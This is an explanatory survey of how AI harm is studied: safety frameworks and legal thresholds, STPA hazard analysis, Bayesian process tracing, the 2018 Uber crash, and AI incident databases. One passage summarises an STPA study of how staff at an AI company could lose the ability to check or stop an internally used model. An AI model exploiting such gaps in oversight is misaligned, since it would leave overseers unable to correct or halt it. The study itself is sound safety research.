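Numerical limits also let outsiders see when a company quietly relaxes its standards. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety policy with specific limits on its models' capabilities, then left them out of the final version. Its Grok 4 model, released between the two, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could point this out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* only because the draft had been specific.

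A precise claim is easier to prove wrong than a vague one. If a company says that its chatbot "rarely" gives dangerous advice, almost any result is compatible with that. If it says "fewer than one conversation in 10,000", then 300 cases in a million conversations refute it. A precise claim without numbers can also be refuted. Someone who says the payday error caused the wrong flags would be proved wrong if a programmer corrected the error and the wrong flags continued. A number has this advantage only if somebody can check it, which is mostly impossible for models of catastrophic risk.

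Researchers cannot interview victims of harms that have not happened yet. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers learned from each accident. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on learning this way, since some harms might be global or irreversible, and a model's capabilities might improve before anyone has built suitable safeguards. A government that waited for testimony about such a harm would be too late to prevent it.

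This is a powerful reason to look ahead, but forecasters and risk modellers are not the only people who can. Engineers can trace how a failure might develop without giving it a probability, and interviewers can ask the people who run today's systems about near misses. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that have already reached people. Researchers studying wrongful benefit stoppages or distressed chatbot users could already interview those affected.

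Touzet and colleagues defend quantification but warn against "quantitative bias", the habit of giving numbers too much weight because they look precise. In their example, an analyst treats every phishing attempt as a separate draw with the same odds. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the analyst would underestimate the chance that one of them eventually gets in.

### Habits, money and mentors

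Many safety researchers trained in machine learning, where people usually show that a method is better by getting a higher score on a shared test. Students learn this from their supervisors. Bo and colleagues interviewed one student whose adviser "just wants to improve on the benchmarks". The student planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Another student's mentors opposed working with human subjects at all. A third, in a highly theoretical group, feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "'woman' research".

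Career worries scored lowest of all the obstacles in the survey. The interviews suggest that they are severe for a few people, mostly junior researchers who depend on one supervisor, and slight for the rest.

Funders also push the field towards quantitative methods. Bo and colleagues point to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute, both aimed mainly at technical alignment work. Sociologists who read such calls for proposals may not apply. One interviewee who reviews grants, however, has seen funders become more open to social research. Another remarked at a conference meant to bring the two fields together that "the safety groups have money and presence".

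AI companies also shape the field. According to Bo and colleagues, the largest ones until recently focused more on what their models could do than on how people used them, and papers from industry attract more citations than papers from universities. Companies and non-profits often lack an ethics board that can approve research on people. A manager at one non-profit gets round this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

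These pressures help to explain why researchers choose to work with computers rather than people. They explain less well why researchers who do study people would choose a large trial over a few dozen cheaper interviews. The audience these researchers hope to convince helps to explain that choice.

### Officials exposed to criticism

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often turn to quantification because outsiders distrust their judgement. Greater accuracy is not always their main reason. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An official who follows a fixed method of calculation can show that she didn't simply favour her friends.

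His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, power companies and rival government agencies disputed the Corps's figures, and in response its economists developed increasingly detailed rules for putting a price on benefits. French state engineers calculated too, but they belonged to a respected elite and had more freedom to use their own judgement. British actuaries, whose authority was also fairly secure, told a parliamentary committee in the 1850s that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's opinion of an insurance company.

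The benefits office manager might face the same pressure as the Corps. If a hostile committee questions her, "one claimant in 200" is easier to defend than a conclusion from twenty interviews, even if she learned more from the interviews about what went wrong. AI safety researchers face similar pressure because they ask governments to restrict a profitable industry, largely over harms that have not happened. Two of the technical researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed wanted policy to be based on evidence such as large controlled experiments.

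Porter wrote about engineers, accountants and actuaries, so his thesis applies to AI safety only by analogy. It also implies that people will keep relying on their own judgment if nobody can force them to justify their decisions, which seems to fit AI companies better than it fits their critics.

### Thresholds in law

Governments have begun to demand justifications from AI companies. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires companies that sign to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, such as "moderate", or "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".

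The Code is stricter about measuring models. Companies normally have to sort each risk into measurable tiers, define those tiers by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also forecast when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. To gather background information, companies can choose from a list of methods that includes web searches, market analyses, interviews with members of the public and consultations with communities. A company could therefore comply without estimating a numerical probability of harm or interviewing anyone, but it could hardly comply without testing its models.

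California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law's only requirement on likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control, so ten thousand wrongful benefit stoppages would not count.

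New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its sponsors amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The companies already preferred thresholds before these laws, so the laws can't have created that preference. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice. The laws will probably entrench the practice, because a company that faces fines over its framework has a reason to pay for model tests and much less reason to pay for anything else.

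### How companies set their limits

AI companies' own safety frameworks contain hardly any probabilities, which suggests that AI safety is not devoted to estimating risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as built largely on "if-then commitments" tied to a model's capabilities.

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

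None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance, the most risk it would accept, in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. A complete statement might read "less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people". Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. OpenAI had one of the few such thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is reached when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

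The frameworks also gave few causal accounts of harm. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or pathways to harm, and xAI gave the most detailed one, a five-step description of how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. Almost no company had a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list.

Stelling and colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling, so it is unsurprising that they give higher marks for numbers. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The grades cover written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the grading. Other reviewers looked at more than the written frameworks and ranked the companies differently. For example, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues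 gave it 21%. None of this affects the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

Some companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this practice as widespread and inconsistent. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1%, and a company releases a model that raises it to 1.2%. A rival then takes 1.2% as its baseline and adds another 0.2 percentage points. After ten such releases the chance is 3%, although each company can truthfully say that it added little. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues graded allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them.

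A capability threshold also stays the same when the world around the model changes. If the number of criminal groups using AI doubles in a year, the risk from a given model may double too, while its score on a hacking test stays the same. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes.

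## Tracing causes through hazard analysis and accident investigation

AI companies' safety frameworks contain few accounts of how a harm would come about. Safety engineers and accident investigators have produced such accounts for decades, the engineers before anything goes wrong and the investigators afterwards. Both need some idea of what it means for an action to harm someone, which philosophers have found hard to define. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer a formal definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They think automated systems need one because machines have no informal sense of harm.

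### When an action harms someone

Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than some default. Let x be the action taken and x′ an alternative, and let o be the actual outcome and o′ a different one. Each outcome has a utility u for the person, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the default d is a number on the same scale. The action x harms her if, for some x′ and o′:

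H1: u(o) < d

H2: x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

The usual test for causation asks whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a more flexible version, in which the analyst may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. This solves the puzzle of the hospital cleaner whose claim a clerk had already picked for a spot check, which would have frozen her payments a day after the software did. Two rules describe her situation:

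spot-check freeze = clerk picks the claim AND no flag

payments stop = flag OR spot-check freeze

Without the flag, the spot check would have stopped her payments, so under the usual but-for test, the software did not cause the freeze. But the spot check never froze anything, because the flag came first. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the flag, the payments continue, so the flag caused the freeze. Suppose full payment has a utility of 1 and a freeze 0.4, and the default is 1 because she is entitled to the money. The freeze leaves her below the default and the flag caused it, so both conditions hold and the flag harmed her.

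Whether an action counts as harm can depend on the choice of default, d. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a customer decides not to tip a waiter. Americans would probably say that the customer harmed the waiter, who relies on tips, but in a country where few people tip, the customer merely failed to benefit the waiter. The action and the lost money are the same in both countries, and only d differs. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting d, and regard this flexibility as a strength of the definition.

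It is less comfortable when more is at stake. They imagine a system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do, but misses one that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what would have happened after a correct diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that his death should be compared with the outcomes possible under that policy, which include some missed tumours. The manager of the benefits office could argue the same way, since the software wrongly stops fewer claims than the clerks did. If she persuaded everyone to set d at 0.4, H1 would fail and the cleaner would not count as harmed. That seems wrong, because the law entitles the cleaner to her money however rarely the office makes mistakes. The hospital's argument is harder to dismiss, since no patient is entitled to a perfect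 diagnosis.

Richens, Beard and Thompson's rival definition uses a default action instead of a default utility, so under it anyone who performs the default action does no harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can follow the guidelines exactly and still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. The benefits office, too, followed its own rule when it froze the cleaner's payments. The objection is good because it separates whether someone caused harm from whether they are to blame.

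A harmful action can prevent a worse outcome. Suppose a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him slightly (utility 0.5), whereas doing nothing would have injured him badly (utility 0). Beckers and colleagues' definition counts this as harm because, holding fixed that the cars never collided, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve. But they call a harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have been worse, so this harm is not strict. Bob replies that the manufacturer has left out an option, because he could have steered round the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. Adding that option to the model makes the harm strict, provided he is right about his driving. Both sides can use the model to see that they disagree about whether Bob could have avoided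 the obstacle, but the model can't settle that question.

### Safety as a problem of control

The definition works only once somebody has written down what affects what. Fault trees and event trees do this by breaking an accident into failures of parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many modern accidents don't fit that pattern, because every part worked as its designers had specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to switch off the engines at touchdown. The sensors on its landing legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded, which was normal for those sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

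In another case, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them all, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is a model of accidents that treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the results. Accidents happen when these commands and feedback fail to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on this model for finding such problems in advance. An analyst could apply its four steps to the benefits office as follows.

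She begins by asking everyone with a stake in the system which losses they want to avoid. These can involve anything they value, so the list can include the cleaner's distress as well as her missing money and the public money that the office loses to fraud. The analyst then names the hazards. STPA defines a hazard narrowly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here it is "the office withholds money from someone entitled to it". The software's misreading of pay dates is one cause of that state, and listing it as the hazard would make other causes easy to overlook. Rent that falls due the same week is an outside condition, which the office cannot control. The analyst then restates the hazard as a safety constraint: the office must not withhold money from someone entitled to it, and if it does, it must notice quickly and pay.

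The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The managers set the freeze rule and the number of caseworkers. The software triggers freezes, and the caseworkers lift them. The caseworkers get feedback from the claimant's file and her reply to the office's letter. If the managers got a weekly report of how much fraud the software had found, but no report of how many flags were wrong, the diagram would show that gap before anyone was harmed.

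Next the analyst takes each command and considers the four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A caseworker never lifts the freeze on an entitled claimant |
| Giving it creates the hazard | The software triggers a freeze because two paydays fall in one month |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The office freezes payments before asking for an explanation |
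| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The freeze continues for weeks after the claimant has explained |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. A caseworker might leave a freeze in place because she has ninety other flags to check, or because the letter went out late and no reply has arrived. She might also take a high score as strong evidence of a second job. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's picture of what it controls its "process model", and in many loss scenarios that model is wrong.

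Each scenario suggests a requirement. The office could send the letter on the day of the freeze, or show the caseworker how often the claimant is paid. It could also make every freeze end after ten days unless a person renews it. That rule would probably have cut the cleaner's eleven weeks without money to ten days, even if nobody had found the payday error. It would also protect claimants from other errors nobody has thought of.

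### The argument over likelihood

Leveson objects to failure probabilities as well as to the focus on failures. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of generators because generators wear out more or less at random, but software does not wear out. The benefits software will misread the same pay dates every time, and a backup copy would produce the same wrong flag. Estimates can be badly wrong even for hardware. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

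In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson (2019) compares official risk assessments with STPA analyses of the same equipment. The official assessment for an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated a loss of external communication as relatively unlikely. Yet lost communication had contributed to a 1994 accident in which American fighter pilots shot down two Black Hawks. The official assessors mostly considered one failure at a time and assumed that the crew would respond correctly. The STPA analysts did neither, and found realistic scenarios for every failure that had been dismissed as improbable. In another case, a navy put a new vessel into service without acting on an STPA analysis of its positioning system. Within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine, and the collision sounded to Leveson like one of the scenarios in the analysis.

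Even Leveson, who invented the method, calls this evidence anecdotal. A long list of scenarios will often include the accident that later happens. A fairer test would also count the scenarios that never happened and compare how many accidents each method prevents for the same money.

Risk modellers object that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Touzet and colleagues argue this even though they include STPA among the useful ways of building scenarios. Suppose the benefits office's analyst finds forty loss scenarios and the office can deal with only five. Leveson and Thomas would rank them by the losses they lead to, but most of the forty lead to the same loss, an entitled claimant not getting her money, so the ranking would not separate them. To choose among these, the office has to count the wrong flags each one causes. The payday error accounts for 150 of the 200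 wrong flags, and a mistyped claim number might account for two.

Leveson proposes assessing the strength of the controls against a hazard instead of its likelihood. For example, a rule that nobody's payments can stop without a caseworker's approval is a stronger control than a poster reminding caseworkers to be careful, and an inspector can see this before the system has handled any claims. The assessment still depends partly on likelihood, because a strong control is one that usually works. Her approach makes most sense for new systems, where a failure rate would be a guess. An office with years of records should use them to calculate the rate.

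### Hazard analyses of AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI projects: a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The four steps worked for all three, with some changes. The losses had to include privacy, creativity and comfort as well as injury. It was also harder to tell who controls whom. A sepsis alert is only advice, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alert in effect controls the doctors.

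Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of loss scenario that older guides to STPA had little reason to consider, in which developers retrain an AI model or people find new uses for it, and its abilities outgrow the safeguards built for the earlier version. In all three projects, the people who built a model often had no way to report problems to the people who had collected its data, sometimes years before. The lead author did most of the analysis herself and checked it with specialists, so the study shows that the method can be used on AI but not that another analyst would find the same hazards.

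A real system closely resembles the invented benefits office. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. In its public register of algorithms, the city stresses that a caseworker always makes the final decision. The study had eight participants from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office (which handles complaints against the city) and two campaigning organisations. Six of them marked up a map of who controls what, and de Troya and colleagues used the results for an STPA.

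In the first loss scenario, a government database is out of date, so Avola wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker accepts it because she believes that a tool that simply applies the law cannot be biased or mistaken. One campaigner added that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement with the tool in writing. In the second scenario, the refused claimant complains. Staff might correct her case without comparing it with others, so nobody would notice that the same error keeps happening. In its own assessment of the tool's effect on people's rights, the city gave no error rate, stating that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without an error rate, an ombudsman or a court would find it hard to tell whether a complaint was an isolated case.

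De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and their scenarios describe what could happen. They could not have built these scenarios from the register alone, which suggests that outsiders' questions improve a hazard analysis. But no one took part as a welfare claimant. An ombudsman's researcher pointed out that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, and a colleague said their own work was more about the human interest than about systems.

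AI companies also use their own models internally to write code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary company of this kind, pieced together from public documents. They looked for ways staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the AI's actions in time to prevent serious harm. Fillingham explains in a blog post that they took this approach because the model, its permissions and its human overseers can all work as designed and still produce an unsafe result together.

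Many of the findings concerned the organisation. The public documents describe several important duties, including assessing catastrophic risk, without naming anyone responsible for them. They name someone who can widen the use of a model but nobody with the same power to narrow it. An order to stop a model can come too late if the warning takes too long to reach the right person. Safeguards can also weaken through a series of reasonable decisions, for example when managers grant a few exceptions and the amount of AI-written code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. A benchmark would not reveal these problems because it tests only the model.

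Carlucci and colleagues stress that someone inside the company may still be responsible for a duty that the public documents don't mention. They also expect that other analysts using the same documents would draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They don't rank the hazards, because that would require figures that only the companies have, and guesses would look more reliable than they were. This is honest, but it also bears out Touzet and colleagues' complaint, because a company that read the paper would know what to check but would have to work out for itself where to start.

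### Testing explanations after the event

An investigator starts with a harm that has happened and must choose between explanations for it. Social scientists call this process tracing when they do it systematically, by searching a single case for evidence that fits one explanation and not its rivals. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera distinguished types of evidence by how much they can prove. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain possible, although passing proves little. A "smoking gun" nearly proves an explanation, but its absence does little to rule the explanation out.

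Suppose that an investigator at the benefits office thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the payday error caused the cleaner's flag. Her hoop test is whether the flag came after the second payday. If the payday error was the cause, it must have. If something else was, such as a typing mistake, the flag might have come after the second payday about half the time. It did come after, so by Bayes' rule the probability rises to:

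(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57

If the flag had come earlier, the probability would have dropped to zero.

She then searches for a log entry that lists the second payment as income from another employer. The office deletes most of its logs, so even if the payday error was the cause, there is only a 0.3 chance of finding one. If something else was the cause, the chance is 0.01. She finds the entry:

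(0.57 × 0.3) / (0.57 × 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.01) = 0.98

Had she found nothing, the probability would have slipped only to just under a half, because most logs are gone anyway.

Her starting figure of 0.4 was a guess, but it matters less than the guesses in a forecast of catastrophe, because a colleague who had started at 0.1 would still have reached 0.87 with the same two pieces of evidence. The office can partly check the other figures by looking up how many logs it keeps. The calculation can still mislead if nobody considered the true explanation, because the investigator may then misjudge how likely the evidence would be without the payday error. Few investigators write out such calculations, but they reason the same way.

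### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is still one of the most detailed public accounts of a death involving an AI system.

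The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, so it was then more than 100 metres away, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in less than 30. The obvious explanation, that the sensors missed her in the dark, fails a hoop test because it requires the car's data to show nothing ahead until the last moment.

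The fault lay in how the software processed the detection. It kept changing its classification of the object, so it could not predict the woman's path. It did not classify her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The car still didn't brake hard. According to KPBS (2019), Uber had not designed the system to brake for an imminent collision. The designers had built in a one-second delay to avoid needless braking after false alarms, and it used up nearly all the remaining time. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 23 metres away. Full braking then could not have prevented the collision, but it might have cut the speed from 43 miles an hour to about 16. The car, a Volvo, also had factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its own system was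 driving.

The employee in the driver's seat was the last safeguard, and she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The NTSB identified her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors at Uber, which had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and rarely checked recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. The board attributed both to an "inadequate safety culture" and criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

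The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. The car's data record what the software did to a tenth of a second, and a camera inside the car filmed the operator. Nobody can test what would have happened with a second employee on board, although it is reasonable to think that one of the two would have looked up. "Safety culture" is even harder to test because it summarizes many decisions, and investigators can't imagine removing it as they could a single event. It is useful because it explains why several safeguards were weak at once. In STAMP's terms, Uber relied on the operator to control the car but had almost no feedback about what she was doing.

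The choice of cause also determines the remedy. Someone who blames the operator will discipline or replace her, leaving the next operator to do the same dull task alone. If the software is blamed instead, engineers will correct how it classifies pedestrians, but a different error may then reach an inattentive operator. The NTSB can only recommend changes. It recommended, among other things, that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, place requirements on companies testing such systems, a recommendation quoted in the regulator's reply (NHTSA, 2020).

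### Hindsight and the single case

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have seen it coming. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he had told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

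This hindsight bias can make an ordinary decision look reckless. An investigator who opens the cleaner's file already knows that the flag was wrong, and immediately notices the two paydays. The caseworker had ninety other flags, and three out of four flags are correct. The investigator should ask what the caseworker could see at the time and how other caseworkers treated similar files. If most of them would also have left the freeze in place, retraining one of them won't help. Hindsight bias is less of a concern in the Uber case, because the operator's job was to watch the road and the danger of not watching it was obvious beforehand.

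Leveson warns that people often stop looking for causes once they have found one. After the NTSB's preliminary report, KQED reported that the car hadn't slowed down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. That was part of the explanation, but an investigator who stopped there would have missed the software's trouble with pedestrians, the delay before braking and the way Uber supervised its operators.

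Even a complete explanation of one accident reveals little about how often such accidents happen. If one death occurs over a given distance driven, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.025 to 5.6. The operators of Uber's test cars may have looked at their phones on hundreds of trips that ended safely, but nobody investigates those trips as closely as a fatal crash.

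The mechanism found in a single case carries over to other systems to the extent that they share the same conditions. After the Tempe crash, any company whose test cars had a lone operator and no check on the operator's attention had reason to worry, while companies whose cars drove with no one on board faced different risks. Similarly, the benefits office can use the explanation of the cleaner's case to check all 3,000 claimants who are paid every four weeks and count how many were affected in the same way.

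### A crash rate and a closed freeway

A company with a large fleet can measure its crash rate as well as explain individual accidents. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in several cities, and over many millions of miles they have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%.

Several of the cars then drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator has to decide whether to bar the cars from freeways.

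The freeway incidents can be unacceptable even if the crash rate is accurate. The rate excludes events without injuries. Even if mistakes at closures led to two more injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had, the company's total would rise from 18 to 20, still 80% below the human figure. An average over so many miles can stay low while the cars handle one rare situation badly. It might also hide a danger to road workers, who spend far more time near construction closures than most people.

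Better reasons to question the 82% are that the company may have done the analysis itself and that the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The figure also covers all injury crashes together, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer than people on every type of road or in the rarest and deadliest crashes. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis should still give the figure a lot of weight, because refusing them would mean more journeys with human drivers.

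The crash rate does little to help a regulator decide whether the cars should be on freeways next week, or to help an engineer correct the fault. Both need to know why the cars entered the closure and whether it could happen again at the next one, where workers might be standing in the road. Taking the cars off freeways while letting them continue on city streets would be consistent with both the crash rate and the causal evidence.

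## Incident databases and incident reporting

A driverless taxi company can calculate its injury crash rate by dividing its injury crashes by the miles its cars have driven. Hardly anyone else who studies harm from AI has both a count of harms and a measure of use. Since 2018, volunteers and public bodies have tried to record the harms in databases of incidents, which are events where an AI system contributed to actual harm. They modeled these on aviation, where investigators publish a detailed report on each accident and every airline can learn from it. AI has few such investigators outside transport, so the databases rely mostly on the news.

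### How the databases collect events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has collected reports since 2019. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how it works. Anyone can submit a news article or other public document through a web form. Editors check it and either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one. An entry needs only an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so the database includes unproven accusations and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

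In late September 2026, the newest entry on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* was number 1,697. In one entry from that month, AI software that a doctor used to transcribe an Australian patient's appointment added a false claim that she took psychedelic mushrooms. Another entry concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife with a network of licence-plate cameras. Police arrested him in 2022, so counting entries by the date they were added would place the case four years too late. Whether AI caused the harm is also debatable, because although AI reads the plates, an officer could misuse an ordinary police database in much the same way.

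The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated the search for AI incidents. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on about 1,000 events that involve AI, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models sort these into incidents, which led to harm; "hazards", which plausibly could; and unrelated events. (A safety engineer would use "hazard" for the source of the danger, not for an event.) The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, an event first labelled an incident is relabelled a hazard. Between 10 and 30 entries a day remain.

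By early October 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AIID. Loose classification accounts for some of the difference. The monitor counts a North Korean missile test as an incident because the missile used AI to change course, and a speech by the head of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, as a hazard because he warned about superintelligent AI. The software is also supposed to merge reports of the same event, but three entries dated 3 October cover overlapping attacks on South Korean financial firms, and two of them mention the same 146 loan agents.

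A third project, the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, grades the harm in each of the AIID's entries and collects no incidents itself. It covers 1,600 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

### Grading harm with a language model

The MIT tracker rates every incident on 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) lists the original ten: physical harm, financial loss, loss of privacy, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, toxic or malicious content, infrastructure damage, property damage and environmental damage. The team later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

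A language model codes each incident in two steps. First it reads the news reports, summarises the incident and identifies the harms. Then it rates their severity using only its own structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. It also writes a short reason for each decision, so that people can trace the source of a wrong rating.

Suppose a newspaper had covered the hospital cleaner whose benefits stopped for eleven weeks. The model might record a financial loss and, if the article mentioned that most of the people wrongly flagged were paid every four weeks, differential treatment. If the reporter hadn't asked how she felt, the model would probably rate her psychological harm as negligible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* uses that label both for slight harm and for no reported harm of that type. The scale also misses harms that build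 up over many events, such as job losses.

In Mylius's early spot-checks, about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which two experts separately graded ten incidents and then settled on joint grades. Before they conferred, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure counts a gap of three levels nine times as much as a gap of one. Several language models agreed with the joint grades at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other.

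That is a low bar, and ten incidents are very few. The result suggests that severity is hard for anyone to judge from news reports. For studying trends, a model has the advantage that it can apply the same standard to every entry. The most consistent model tested, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, gave the same answer 94% of the time when asked again, though it could repeat a mistake just as consistently.

### Harm to people who never used the system

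In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified by hand 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, taken from the AIID and a similar database, AIAAIC. Two researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, classified the rest separately and discussed every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups of people harmed, and every contributing failure.

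In most incidents, the people harmed had not used the system. They included women whose faces appeared in fake pornography, companies defrauded by callers imitating their executives, and magazine editors overwhelmed by machine-written stories. Malicious use was the most common failure, occurring in 198 incidents (about 40%). Problems with how people used the system, malicious or not, contributed to 301 incidents. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, contributed to 56.

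Some harms needed two failures, as when a chatbot invented court cases and lawyers cited them without checking. Either a more accurate chatbot or a more careful lawyer would have prevented the harm, so incident coding gives a rough account of how the harm happened as well as a count of incidents.

An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that most harm fell on the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, and they may be right, since a fake video mainly endangers the person it shows. But the earlier study's use of language models to code incidents could also explain some of the difference, as could definitions. Li and colleagues count people as "interacting" only if they use a system directly and intentionally. The cleaner never chose to use the benefits software, so under that definition she is a third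 party, but another coder might say she was interacting with it.

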